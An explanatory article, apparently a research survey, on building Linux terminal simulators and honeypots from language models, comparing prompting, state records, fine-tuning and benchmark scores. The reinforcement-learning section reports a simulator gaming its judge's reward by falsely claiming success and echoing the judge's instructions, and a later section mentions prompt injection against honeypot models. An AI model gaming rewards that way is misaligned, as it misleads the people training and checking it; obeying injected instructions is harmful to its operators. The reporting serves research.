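To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 commands right, a simulator would need to be right on about 99.5% of commands. Even 95% is optimistic at present, because Ragsdale and Boppana's best model exactly predicted the output of fewer than half of their test commands.

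*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) made the same calculation for text games. GPT-4's best accuracy was 59.9% on actions that changed the game in a non-trivial way, which would leave less than a 1% chance of ten correct predictions in a row. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *World Models* (2026), a survey, still lists errors that compound over long simulations among the main limitations of using language models as simulators.

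Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they tend to come in groups. Some commands are much harder to predict than others. If the description of the starting state leaves out a directory, every command that uses it may get a wrong reply. If the simulator fails to track a deletion, the deleted file can keep appearing in later listings.

An administrator can't work out from average accuracy alone how many sessions will be free of errors. Suppose a simulator gets 95% of replies right over many sessions of 20 commands, which is an average of one error per session. The share of error-free sessions could be anywhere from 0%, if every session contains exactly one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall in 5% of the sessions. If errors occur independently, it is about 36%.

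AgentWorldBench doesn't measure how well a simulator performs after its own mistakes, because it supplies the real history before every prediction. If the simulator gets the third reply wrong, it still receives the correct one before predicting the fourth, whereas in actual use it would have to continue from its mistake. Keeping track of earlier changes is difficult even with the correct history. In the Qwen team's program checks on terminal samples, the best score for tracking changes was about 56%, compared with 89% for reproducing errors.

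Requiring every reply to be perfect may be too strict, because some mistakes, such as a wrong timestamp in a listing, rarely change what the next command does. A more useful test runs the whole session on both systems, without restoring the snapshot between commands, and lets the simulator continue from its own replies. The tester then compares the final states as well as the individual replies.

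Comparing final states can reveal errors that scoring a single reply misses. Suppose a disk is 97% full, but the simulator reports that it is 17% full. An administrator checks the free space, copies 50 GB of files to the disk as a backup, and then deletes the originals. The simulator predicts that the copy will succeed and, correctly, that the deletion will remove the originals and print nothing. On the real system, the copy runs out of space, and if the administrator doesn't notice, the deletion destroys the only complete set of files. The simulator's last reply would get full marks for output similarity and state-change overlap, but its final state would contain a complete backup that doesn't exist on the real disk.

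## Building a simulator from a large language model

Degrave turned a chatbot into a simulated shell with a few sentences of instructions. A large general-purpose model still needs no special training for this, but matching a real machine takes a much longer prompt. The terminal prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* has five parts: the task, the permitted actions, the initial state, example turns and special conditions. Only the initial state and any special conditions change from session to session.

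### The five parts of the prompt

The task description contains an instruction to predict exactly what the terminal will show next, along with rules for side effects, errors and layout. Without it, a chat model that receives `rm -r old` would probably explain the command or warn the user about it. Models can also gradually stop following their instructions. McKee and Noever expected that an intruder might use a ChatGPT honeypot for hours before someone had to reset its instructions. Software can reduce this risk by resending the instructions with every command.

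The best length for the simulator's instructions isn't obvious. The Qwen team had an agent write them by studying real sessions, drafting a prompt and revising it ten times in response to the simulator's errors. Twelve runs produced prompts ranging from about 30 to 1,100 lines, which people then checked. The team used all twelve across its training data, partly so that the simulator would not depend on one wording.

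The second part defines the permitted actions, which are keystrokes with a waiting time. In one example from the official test prompt, an agent types `aws --version`, and half a second later the screen shows only the typed command. The agent then presses nothing, waits another second and sees the version number. A model that did not know about waiting times might print the version too early or treat the empty action as a new command. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added an instruction that the simulator must never invent commands nobody typed.

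The initial state in the Qwen team's example gives the versions of Ubuntu, Python and several other programs, the memory, the free disk space and the working directory. It doesn't name any files in that directory, so the model would have to invent the output of the first `ls`. According to *SBASH*, an early simulated shell called shelLM similarly had no information about whether `.bashrc`, a file of shell settings, existed. To preview `rm -r`, an administrator would have to supply a full listing of the directory with owners and permissions, the user's identity and a list of any other disks attached below that directory.

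Gaps in the description can also make a model predict errors that wouldn't occur. If the description doesn't mention a program, the model may output "command not found" even though the real machine has it. Long and colleagues therefore instruct their simulator to treat anything missing from its records as unknown.

Showing the model example turns is easier than describing what output looks like. The Qwen team's prompt has eight, beginning with a download from GitHub that takes several seconds to print its progress. But no set of examples covers everything. In one test, an agent typed an 80-line script into the terminal, and Bash put a `>` in front of each continued line. This had not appeared earlier in the session, and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the official prompt, started partway through the script and left out much of it. The judge gave that reply 30 out of 100. Long and colleagues' system, which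 retrieved three similar cases from other sessions, scored 90.

Examples can also cause errors, because the simulator may copy a file name or version number from another machine into its reply. Long and colleagues' software checks whether a retrieved example shares names with the current session. If it doesn't, the software hides unfamiliar values and uses the example mainly for its format.

The last part sets special conditions, such as a nearly full disk that makes the installation fail. Without this part, the model would probably predict that the installation succeeds, because the initial state has ample free space. The model may still not follow the instructions. When the Qwen team used programs to check terminal sessions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met the special conditions in 68.7% of cases. A tester who asks for a full disk should therefore check that the simulator produced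 one.

### Keeping state in the conversation

The simplest way to keep track of changes is to leave them in the conversation and send all of it to the model with each new command, as shelLM did. *LLM in the Shell* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2023) describes shelLM as a honeypot built to be harder to recognise than existing ones. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, and its prompt combined examples with instructions to reason step by step. Cyber Security News reported that the prompts emphasised precision, realism and secrecy. Secrecy suits a honeypot but would be a fault in a preview tool, because an administrator needs to know which parts of a reply are guesses.

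Bridges and colleagues write that experts often failed to identify shelLM's simulated replies, but that its developers ran into slow responses and a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) that might be too small. shelLM's developers later published *VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025), a framework meant to imitate more than one kind of service, and tested it on 89 human attackers. Both tests measured how believable the simulations were, not how accurately they reproduced a real system's behavior.

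The "16k" in the name of shelLM's model refers to its context window of about 16,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Terminal samples in AgentWorldBench average 12,900 tokens including the instructions, so a sample of average length would fill about 80% of that window. Newer models can process far more, and the Qwen team trained its simulator on sessions of up to 256,000 tokens.

A larger window doesn't make a long history cheap. If each command and its reply add *t* tokens, the history that the software sends over a session of *n* commands comes to

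$$t\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1)) = \frac{t\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

At 500 tokens per turn, the hundredth request contains about 50,000 tokens of history, and the whole session adds up to nearly 2.5 million.

Developers can shorten the history, as Cowrie does by keeping only the last ten commands. *HoneyGPT* (2024) removes parts of it based on importance and age. But importance is hard to judge in advance. `rm notes.txt` takes up one line and prints nothing, while installing a package may fill several screens. If the software drops the deletion but keeps an earlier listing that includes `notes.txt`, the model will probably list the file again.

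Errors also occur when the whole history fits in the model's context window. *SBASH* notes that a simulated shell may print the wrong directory if the user changes directory with `cd` and later runs `pwd`. The model doesn't store the current directory, so it has to work it out again from the commands in the conversation.

The conversation also preserves the model's own mistakes. Suppose a simulator lists a file called `backup.sql` that doesn't exist on the real machine. The listing is now part of the history, and a model that stays consistent with it will go on to give the file a size, an owner and contents. The simulation could therefore move further from the real system with each reply, even if its output contains no contradictions.

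### Keeping state in a separate record

Alternatively, the software around the model can store the system state and update it after every command. *LLMHoney* (2025) keeps a virtual file system outside the model and adds information from it to the prompt. In *HydraPoT* (2026), a router can send each command to Cowrie, to a small local model, or to a larger model in the cloud. All three share one record of the state. The software puts the latest version into a model's prompt and updates the record from the reply, so a file created by one can appear in another's listing.

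Since silent deletions also have to reach the record, Trace2Env, the system that Long and colleagues built, has the model predict the changes as well as the text. It handles a command in these steps:

1. The software gives the model the command, the session so far, the current record and relevant material from old sessions on similar systems.
2. The model can look up details, such as the exact text of an earlier reply.
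3. It proposes the text to print and a list of changes, for example that `report.txt` no longer exists.
4. The software applies the changes to a copy of the record and checks them.
5. If they pass, the software saves the changes and prints the reply.

When the user later types `cat report.txt`, the record shows that the file is gone, so the model can predict the error message even if the file was deleted fifty commands earlier.

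The checks confirm only that a change concerns something the record can store, has the right type of value and breaks no known rule. If the model proposes that `rm *.log` deletes sixteen files when it should delete four, the change can pass the checks, and the software will save the error in the record. In the configuration that Long and colleagues tested, the software discards the changes in a proposal that fails the checks but keeps its text. The screen could then show a successful installation while the record contains no new package.

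The proposal also has a field where the model lists what it could not establish. The model is still allowed to make up plausible contents for a file it has no information about, but it must note that it did so. That list, shown beside the predicted output, would help an administrator previewing a command, provided the model is good at recognising its own guesses.

The material from old sessions is meant for systems that can't be copied but have logs. For the terminal, Long and colleagues recorded 20 sessions totaling 334 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol used them to work out which kinds of action occur, which facts the record needs to store, and how the terminal usually responds. They call the result a "worldbook", and it also keeps the original replies. It contains evidence about how such systems behave, but details of the files on a particular server have to come from the initial state or the current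 session.

Long and colleagues tested longer sessions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent completed 93% of the tasks in the real game and 97% in a version simulated by a prompted model. But when they replayed the agent's simulated actions in the real game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded. With Trace2Env as the simulator, the agent completed 88% of the tasks, and 85% still succeeded in the replay.

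One task was to put two boxes of tissues on a coffee table. The agent typed a `put` command that the real game doesn't accept. The prompted simulator reported that the box was on the table, let the agent fetch another box, and then reported success. Trace2Env returned a message that nothing had happened and kept the box in the agent's hands. The agent asked for help, found that the right command was `move`, and finished the task.

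The separate record probably helped, but Trace2Env had also drawn on 40 successful sessions of the game, from which it could learn the valid commands. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A household with a few dozen objects is much easier to record than a server. Long and colleagues ran the replay test only in two text games, not in terminal sessions.

### Training a model as a simulator

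A developer can also train the model to act as a simulator. The Qwen team released two such simulators in June 2026. The larger has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token, while the smaller has 35 billion and uses 3 billion. The team trained both in three stages, starting from general-purpose Qwen3.5 models.

In the first stage, continual pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in recorded sessions. The sessions came from machines that the team ran to record them and from public sources such as terminal recordings. The team added texts on subjects such as cybersecurity, medicine and law because simulating a hospital system, for example, requires some medical knowledge.

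Many replies in these sessions mostly repeat the request, so the team used only 5% or 10% of the tokens in those replies as training targets, to avoid wasting effort on text that is easy to predict. But the screen after a silent `rm` shows little except the typed command and a new prompt, so replies to some destructive commands may have been in this group. The model could still learn the effects of those commands from the output of later ones, such as a listing without the deleted file.

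The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to reason in writing before predicting a reply. The team had another model make three attempts at each example, and a judge selected the best one or rejected all three. This left 7,094 examples, including 1,580 terminal sessions.

Reasoning helps when a reply depends on several earlier facts. In one example, a command uses `curl` to fetch data from a local server and passes it to a JSON formatter. The model inferred that the server had never started because Node.js was missing, so `curl` would fail silently. The formatter would then receive no input and report a specific error. In another session, the model counted the characters in a file one by one, including the line breaks, and correctly predicted a size of 53 bytes. The team chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't indicate how often the reasoning succeeds.

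In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model made its own predictions, and training reinforced those that received a high reward. The team used 92,308 samples, 34,125 of them from terminals. It took only one turn from each session, because training on several turns with the same history soon collapsed.

The reward combined a judge's marks with program checks, in a ratio of nine to one. If *m* is the average of the judge's five marks, each from 1 to 5, and *c* is 1 when the prediction passes the program check and 0 when it fails, a weighted sum of the two gives

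$$R = 0.9 \times 5m + 0.1 \times 25c$$

The model raised the judge's part of the reward by falsely claiming success and by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. If a false claim raised the average mark from 3 to 4, it would add 4.5 to the reward, while failing the program check would subtract only 2.5, so the total could still rise. Only some of the samples had a program check, so the team's other remedies were probably at least as important.

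The team tracked the smaller model through 440 steps of this stage. The format score made 90% of its eventual improvement within 90 steps, while the consistency score took about 250, so the model evidently learned to format terminal replies sooner than it learned to keep track of the simulated machine's state. The factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 and was the lowest of the five scores throughout.

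Meta's Code World Model (2025) applies similar training to program execution. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes it as an openly available 32-billion-parameter model trained on actions and results from code interpreters and Docker containers to simulate programs step by step. That could help with scripts in which a command's effect depends on an earlier calculation, such as the clean-up script that ended up with an empty path. The Qwen team did not test it, so there is no terminal score to compare with the others here.

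### Scores on terminal sessions

Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model working from a prompt, had the highest terminal score in the Qwen team's comparison, at 59.18. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model came second with 57.73. The team also compared its simulators with the models they started from:

| Model | Judge's score, 0 to 100 | Special conditions met | Errors reproduced | Earlier changes tracked |
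|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 55.30 | 47.0% | 65.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.73 | 59.0% | 77.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 46.13 | 32.5% | 50.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 53.96 | 50.0% | 67.3% | 46.3% |

Training added 7.8 points to the smaller model's score but only 2.4 to the larger model's. The larger model improved more clearly on the program checks, by 8.5 to 12 percentage points. It still failed nearly half of the checks on earlier changes, the most important checks for an administrator rehearsing a multi-step procedure.

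The judge's score of 59.18 corresponds to an average mark of about 3.4 out of 5, not to 59% of replies being correct. A simulator could reach that score if every reply earned a three or a four and none was entirely right, or if 59% of the replies were perfect and the rest got the lowest mark. These two simulators would be very different to work with. The other columns give percentages, but only for cases the team selected because their outcome was predictable enough for a program to check.

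The 1.45-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model may also be due to chance. When Long and colleagues compared systems on the same 354 terminal samples, the standard errors of the differences were mostly around one point.

They also tested newer models with the official prompt. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 60.65, slightly higher than every model in the Qwen team's comparison, although nobody had trained it specifically as a simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76. The two differed most on format, where DeepSeek's model scored 77.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.2. They were closer on factuality, at 44.9 and 41.7.

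Trace2Env raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 65.42 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's to 64.12. For GPT-5.6 Sol, format improved most, by 14.5 points, and consistency least, by 5.8, although a main purpose of the system is to keep the state consistent. To find out which parts were responsible, Long and colleagues removed some of them. Their results for GPT-5.6 Sol put the full system slightly lower, at 64.89:

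| Version | Judge's score | Cost per prediction | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official prompt only | 55.76 | about $0.04 | 26 seconds |
| Trace2Env's software, without old sessions or a record | 60.14 | $0.04 | 17 seconds |
| Trace2Env with one fixed retrieval and no further lookups | 63.09 | $0.05 | 20 seconds |
| Trace2Env without the record of the state | 63.91 | $0.14 | 28 seconds |
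| Full Trace2Env | 64.89 | $0.19 | 38 seconds |

Removing the record lowered the score by 0.97 points, with a standard error of 0.78, so it may have made no difference. AgentWorldBench is a poor test of the record's value, though, because it supplies the correct history, where the model can usually find an earlier deletion. The record should matter more when the simulator continues from its own replies or when the history no longer fits in the context window.

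Trace2Env seemed to help in some cases. In one session, an agent had installed a statistics package and later asked for another, called pandas. GPT-5.6 Sol with the official prompt predicted that only pandas would be installed. Trace2Env, which had a record of the installed packages and an old session showing what pandas needs, correctly predicted that the installer would add two more packages and gave the right version numbers.

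The old sessions helped most when they covered the same task. Adding material from them, together with the record, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 17.9 points on the 42 samples whose tasks appeared in those sessions, but by only 3.7 points on the other 312. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 0.6 points on those 312, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. An administrator with logs of the same job on a similar server could therefore expect a much better preview than one trying a job for the first time.

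## Building a simulator from a smaller model

Recorded sessions helped GPT-5.6 Sol most when they covered the same job it was simulating. Smaller models, which have about 60 million to about 10 billion parameters and can run on local hardware, depend far more on such records because they store much less information about Linux. Ragsdale and Boppana trained a model with 220 million parameters on half a million commands that they had run on one kind of machine. It has less than a thousandth as many parameters as the larger Qwen-AgentWorld simulator. In their test, their model predicted that machine's output better than two general-purpose OpenAI models did, although both were small and are now old.

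### Reasons to run a model locally

The most obvious reason to use a smaller model is cost. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about four cents per prediction with the official prompt, so predictions for a honeypot that receives 100,000 commands a month would cost about $4,000 a month. A local model costs only the hardware and electricity, and a small one doesn't need much hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 220 million parameters takes up 0.44 GB of memory and one with 3 billion takes up 6 GB, while the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model needs almost 800 GB. *LLMHoney* tested 13 models on a Mac with an M2 processor and 8 GB of memory, and 11 of them had between 360 million and 3.8 billion parameters.

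Privacy may matter more to an administrator, because a useful preview of `rm -r` would require sending the full directory listing to the provider of a cloud model. Honeypot owners need to protect the intruder's commands, which may exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. If a cloud provider trains on those commands, the method could become public before the fix does. *SBASH* rules out cloud models for that reason. Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens raise similar concerns about cloud models that write shell commands, and they tested 22 open models on that task instead.

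A local model also works without an internet connection, which an administrator may not have while repairing a network.

### Where a smaller model falls short

According to *SBASH*, a smaller model may give less accurate replies and invent more. *ReconPotBench* gives an idea of how large the difference is. Its test consists of 1,032 sessions of three commands, each session inspecting one aspect of a Linux machine, such as its network interfaces. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each reply agreed with the real machine's reply in meaning, kind of information and form. It also judged whether details such as addresses and port numbers stayed the same through the session. These are some of the results, with the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode switched off:

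| Simulator | Parameters | Replies that agreed with the real ones | Consistent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 20% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | not published | 30% | 15% |
| Cowrie | none (fixed rules) | 17% | 45% |

The smallest model hardly ever produced the right kind of reply, which suggests that it stores little about what these utilities print. But size explains only part of the variation. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B's replies matched the real ones 21% of the time and Hunyuan-7B's 3%.

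Consistency was poor at every size. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the larger ones, probably because its replies contained less information for later replies to contradict. The judge rated its replies 0.72 out of 5 for usefulness to an intruder, compared with 2.64 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Some of the inconsistencies may have come from the test, which gave every simulator the same commands. The second command could refer to a network interface that the real machine had but the simulator hadn't listed.

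Replies also tended to get worse over a session. Qwen3-14B's agreement fell from 26% on the first command to 10% on the third. The model may have lost track of the session, or the third command may have been harder, since the first always concerned the network and the third always concerned the hardware.

Long outputs are another weakness, because each token is a chance to go wrong. In Ragsdale and Boppana's 2026 training data, the average output was about 48 tokens long as split by CodeT5, the model family that includes their 220-million-parameter model. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get a 48-token output entirely right about 62% of the time, and a 500-token directory listing less than 1% of the time. The same calculation applies to large models, but their accuracy per token is usually higher.

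Training can make up for some of the missing knowledge, but few datasets pair commands with their results. The closest Ragsdale and Boppana found was NL2CMD, which pairs commands with English descriptions. Its creators ran each command and threw away those that failed, so the dataset has no examples of errors.

In 2024, Otal and Canbaz fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on shell data from a different source, Cowrie, according to a survey by Bridges and colleagues. The model's output became more like Cowrie's. Cowrie itself imitates a real shell, so a model that learns from it will also learn its mistakes, though the closer match is a good result if Cowrie is the standard.

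### Generating commands from grammars

ShIOEnv produces training data by writing commands, running them and recording what happens. Picking arguments at random from a pool shared by all commands mostly produces error messages. For example, `--output=source` makes `df` print only the column that names each disk's source, but `grep` and `uname` don't accept it. Training data built from thousands of such attempts would repeat the same few errors about invalid options.

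Ragsdale and Boppana therefore wrote a grammar for each of 86 commands from the manual pages. A grammar is a set of rules that replace one symbol with others until only literal text is left. For `df`, the rules can turn "argument" into "long option", then into `--output=` followed by a column name, and finally into `--output=source`. When a command takes a file, the grammar uses file names from the machine that will run it, so a generated `rm` command can delete a file that exists. The grammars have 6,222 rules in total. They also cover ways of combining commands, such as sending one command's output to another or saving it in a file.

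The software adds arguments one at a time until the command is complete. It then runs the command in a microVM, saves the execution record and resets the machine.

A valid command can still be a poor training example. `uname` prints information about the system: `-s` prints the kernel's name, `-r` prints its release number, and `-a` prints everything. `uname -a -s -r` therefore gives the same output as `uname -a`, so a model can't learn from this example what `-s` and `-r` do.

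To detect such cases, ShIOEnv removes arguments in every possible combination, runs each shortened command from a fresh snapshot, and checks whether the result has changed:

| Arguments kept | What `uname` prints | Has the result changed? |
|---|---|---|
| `-a -s` | everything | no |
| `-a -r` | everything | no |
| `-s -r` | kernel name and release | yes |
| `-a` | everything | no |
| `-s` | kernel name | yes |
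| `-r` | kernel release | yes |
| none | kernel name | yes |

Ragsdale and Boppana call a command irreducible if every one of these removals changes the result. Otherwise they give it a score between 0 and 1, in which the versions that keep more arguments count for more because they are closer to the original. If the weight is the number of arguments kept, the score here is

$$\frac{2 + 1 + 1 + 0}{2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44$$

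The numerator is the sum of the weights of the four versions that changed the result, and the denominator is the sum of all seven weights. The formula can also be read as counting the command's name, which adds 1 to every weight and gives 8/16, or 0.5. On that reading, `uname -a` by itself scores 1, because removing its only argument changes the output.

A command with *n* arguments has $2^n - 1$ shortened versions, so one with 12 arguments would need 4,095 extra runs. Ragsdale and Boppana ran at most 64 of these versions per command, chosen at random. For commands with 12 arguments, this changed the score by only about 0.03 on average.

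The grammars helped with redundancy as well as errors. About 59% of the commands they produced scored above 0.5, compared with 25% of commands with random arguments.

### The test on 357 commands

For the main test, Ragsdale and Boppana used CodeT5-base, the 220-million-parameter model, which its developers had already trained on program code. They trained it further on 500,000 commands from the grammars to predict each command's printed output and state changes, then tested it on the 357 commands from honeypot logs.

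GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had no special training. Their prompt described the machine, including its memory, environment variables and the files in its working directory. Ragsdale and Boppana changed Cowrie's fake file system and settings to match the real machine.

| Simulator | Exact match | Output similarity | State-change overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-base, trained on commands from grammars | 0.457 | 0.735 | 0.578 |
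| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.247 | 0.593 | 0.570 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.171 | 0.582 | 0.164 |
| Cowrie | 0.165 | 0.345 | 0.248 |

The trained model got about 163 of the 357 commands exactly right, GPT-4.1-mini about 88 and Cowrie about 59. None of them would be accurate enough for an administrator about to run a destructive command. The scoring also ignored differences in numbers, so some of the trained model's outputs that counted as right may have had wrong file sizes or disk totals.

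On state changes, the trained model scored only 0.008 higher than GPT-4.1-mini, which is what a simulator would gain by getting three more of the 357 commands completely right instead of completely wrong. GPT-4.1-mini had a description of the machine but had not seen any commands run there. OpenAI released it in April 2025 as a cheaper version of a larger model, and a current large model would probably track changes better. The test therefore supports only the claim that, with enough data from one machine, a very small model can predict that machine's printed output better than a modest general-purpose model working from a description.

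Ragsdale and Boppana repeated the comparison on three systems with different files, two running versions of Ubuntu and one running Debian. The models trained on commands from grammars averaged 0.462 for exact match and 0.719 for output similarity, so the main result wasn't specific to one system. State-change overlap averaged 0.591 but varied more between systems.

The method of choosing commands mattered more than their number:

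| Training commands | Number | Exact match | Output similarity | State-change overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NL2CMD | 500,000 | 0.241 | 0.510 | 0.488 |
| Random arguments | 500,000 | 0.333 | 0.605 | 0.383 |
| From grammars | 100,000 | 0.353 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| From grammars | 300,000 | 0.426 | 0.715 | 0.523 |
| From grammars | 500,000 | 0.457 | 0.735 | 0.578 |

When trained on 100,000 commands from the grammars, the model did better on every measure than when trained on 500,000 from either of the other sources. Increasing the number of grammar commands to 500,000 improved its predictions of printed output but not of state changes. Ragsdale and Boppana think performance on state changes depends on which kinds of change the training commands cause. If few of them alter a firewall rule, for instance, adding more commands in the same mix won't teach the model much about firewalls.

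Removing redundant commands improved the state changes. When Ragsdale and Boppana trained the model only on grammar-generated commands that scored at least 0.5, overlap rose from 0.578 to 0.631 and exact match from 0.457 to 0.482. Output similarity stayed at 0.735. Training only on the commands below 0.5 lowered all three measures, with overlap falling to 0.392.

They recommend keeping some redundant commands, however. People do type `uname -a -s -r`, and a simulator needs examples showing that the extra arguments change nothing.

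The 86 commands make up 85% of those in the attackers' logs. Another 13% are tools such as `sed` and `awk`, whose arguments can contain small programs. A model has to work through the program as well as recognise the options to predict what these tools do. The remaining 2% involve other systems, whose behaviour ShIOEnv can't record reliably. The list would probably cover a smaller share of an administrator's commands, since it has no package manager or database client.

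### Writing only the part that varies

Much of what a command prints, such as the headings in `df` output, is the same on every machine, and a small model can waste effort and make mistakes reproducing it. Ragsdale and Boppana (2026) supply this text ready-made and have the model write only the rest, a method they call template gap reconstruction.

One example is the command `stat --printf="size=%s\n" ./a.txt`, which prints a file's size in a format the user chooses. For a 128-byte file, it prints `size=128` and a line break. The template consists of `size=` and the line break, with gaps before, between and after them. The model leaves the outer gaps empty and writes `128` in the middle one, and the software joins the pieces.

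Ragsdale and Boppana used software to build the templates from recorded command outputs. They ran commands on machines with 25 different file systems and various kernels, memory sizes and users, and collected 18.7 million outputs. The software groups the outputs of commands that have the same form and exit status, such as every successful `ls -la` of some directory, and uses only groups with at least 32 outputs. It takes the first output in a group as the template, compares it with each of the others in turn, and removes from the template whatever the two don't share.

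Comparing `size=128` with `size=4096` would keep `size=` and the line break. Comparing `size=128` with `size=182` would also keep two digits that appear in the same order in both by chance. Such coincidences rarely persist across 32 outputs, which is a good reason to require that many.

When the simulator receives a new command, a second model reads it and picks a template. If none fits, the second model can pick an empty one, and the main model then writes the whole output. In the test, 94.2% of the second model's choices were compatible with the real output. In 4% of cases, it picked a template containing text that the real output didn't have. The main model can't correct these errors because the software always copies the template's text into the reply.

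The test used 1,000 commands and five models with about 60 million to 600 million parameters. Average output similarity was 0.789 when the models wrote the whole output and 0.808 when they used templates. Using the best available template for each command raised the average by less than 0.02, to 0.824, but Ragsdale and Boppana could identify that template only by looking at the real output.

The effect on some outputs was larger than the average. Similarity rose from 0.742 to 0.879 where the best template covered between half and three quarters of the output, but fell from 0.790 to 0.765 where more than 256 characters were left to write.

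These scores also give credit for text that the software copied. Ragsdale and Boppana therefore scored the generated text separately, using the best template for each command:

| Characters left to write | Similarity of the generated text |
|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.860 |
| 17–64 | 0.774 |
| 65–256 | 0.699 |
| More than 256 | 0.510 |

The score for the generated text alone is more informative for an administrator. In the `stat` example, a model that wrote `999` instead of `128` would get every digit wrong, so the generated text would score 0. The whole output would still score 0.67, because six of its nine characters, counting the line break, would be right.

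The method also shortens the text the model has to write, by 26% to 38% in the training data, depending on how the model divides text into tokens. That should make replies faster, but choosing a template takes time, and Ragsdale and Boppana did not measure how long a complete reply takes.

Template gap reconstruction handles one command at a time and predicts only printed text, so it keeps no record of a deletion that prints nothing. Ragsdale and Boppana suggest combining it with a system that tracks the machine's state.

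### Keeping track of files with a 3-billion-parameter model

*A Multi-Agent Framework for High-Interaction Terminal Simulation* (Wei, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, called MANTIS, which keeps the simulated files outside the language model and shortens the session's history as it grows. According to Ragsdale and Boppana, the replies come from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on recorded Linux commands and their outputs.

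A routing model first sorts the commands and sends some of them to external tools instead of the smaller model. This lets the simulator support interactive programs, which keep waiting for input after they start and are hard to imitate with a single reply. Routing also protects against prompt injection, in which an intruder types an instruction to the language model instead of a command, hoping to make it drop its role.

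*SBASH* likewise proposes running certain commands for real. `date` is an obvious candidate because a simulated shell has to print the actual time, which an ordinary program can look up. Similarly, software that stores the simulated files can answer `pwd` or a plain `ls` without a language model. Cowrie has always worked this way and was by far the most consistent system in *ReconPotBench*. A design like MANTIS combines this consistency with a language model for commands that have no hand-written rules.

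Wei and colleagues report an accuracy of over 95% on sessions of several commands, more than 9% better than earlier systems. This is much higher than any other result for a smaller model here, but the results aren't quite comparable. Wei and colleagues describe terminal simulation as a kind of Turing test, so their figure may reflect believability more than fidelity. The system is already good enough for many uses if 95% of whole sessions are right, but if the figure counts single replies, many long sessions could still contain an error.

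The simulators in *ReconPotBench* kept no separate record of the state, and no language model among them was consistent in more than 21% of sessions. The contrast with MANTIS fits the idea that a small model needs such a record. But the two tests used different models, commands and scoring, so we can't tell from them how much the record helps.

### Size, training data and output format

Someone who wants to improve a small simulator can choose a larger model, collect better training data or change what the model has to write. Ragsdale and Boppana's template test allows a rough comparison, because all five models learned from the same million commands on one machine:

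| Model | Parameters | Output similarity without templates | Output similarity with templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-small | 60 million | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| CodeT5-base | 220 million | 0.823 | 0.835 |
| ByT5-small | 300 million | 0.775 | 0.794 |
| ByT5-base | 580 million | 0.784 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 600 million | 0.775 | 0.811 |

Within each family, the larger model scored higher, by 0.032 for CodeT5 and 0.009 for ByT5. Across families, size did not predict performance well. Without templates, the smallest of the five models beat the largest, which had ten times as many parameters. CodeT5's earlier training on program code may have helped. Templates improved every model by between 0.012 and 0.036, about as much as moving to the larger model in the same family. ByT5-small with templates scored higher than ByT5-base without them.

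The choice of training data made a much bigger difference. In the 357-command test, replacing the commands from NL2CMD with the same number from grammars raised CodeT5-base's output similarity by 0.225. The two tests used different commands, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

Sladić and others reached a similar conclusion in *Improving LLM-based SSH honeypots through prompting and fine-tuning* (2026). According to Ragsdale and Boppana's summary, they compared prompting with fine-tuning in seven open models that can run locally, and found that the benefit of fine-tuning depended on how well the training data covered the commands. A prompt may therefore be better for an unusual job, since fine-tuning on other commands adds little knowledge of it.

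A model that starts with more knowledge can also be trained on fewer examples. Wei and colleagues released 28,045 recorded pairs of commands and outputs with their 3-billion-parameter system, while Ragsdale and Boppana used half a million for CodeT5-base. Larger models may also gain less from training. In the Qwen team's results, training improved the 35-billion-parameter simulator far more than the 397-billion-parameter one.

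Some methods that help large models do not work reliably in small ones. When Jacobs and colleagues had local models translate English requests into shell commands, retrieving reference material and reasoning step by step sometimes made the results worse. Reasoning also gave mixed results in *ReconPotBench*, where the task was to predict output instead. Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with real replies from 18% to 15% and raised the 14-billion-parameter model's from 20% to 21%.

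Hobbyists have also trained small models to act as a Linux terminal. One example is LaaLM. Its results are self-reported, so they are weaker evidence than a test that compares several systems on the same commands.

The best-tested small simulators don't receive the machine's current state, and better training data of the same kind wouldn't fix that. Ragsdale and Boppana's model receives only the command, so everything it can predict about the machine's files comes from training. If someone adds a file after training, the model can't include it in a listing. Ragsdale and Boppana write that a simulator for more than one machine would need the current system state as an input and would have to update it after each command.

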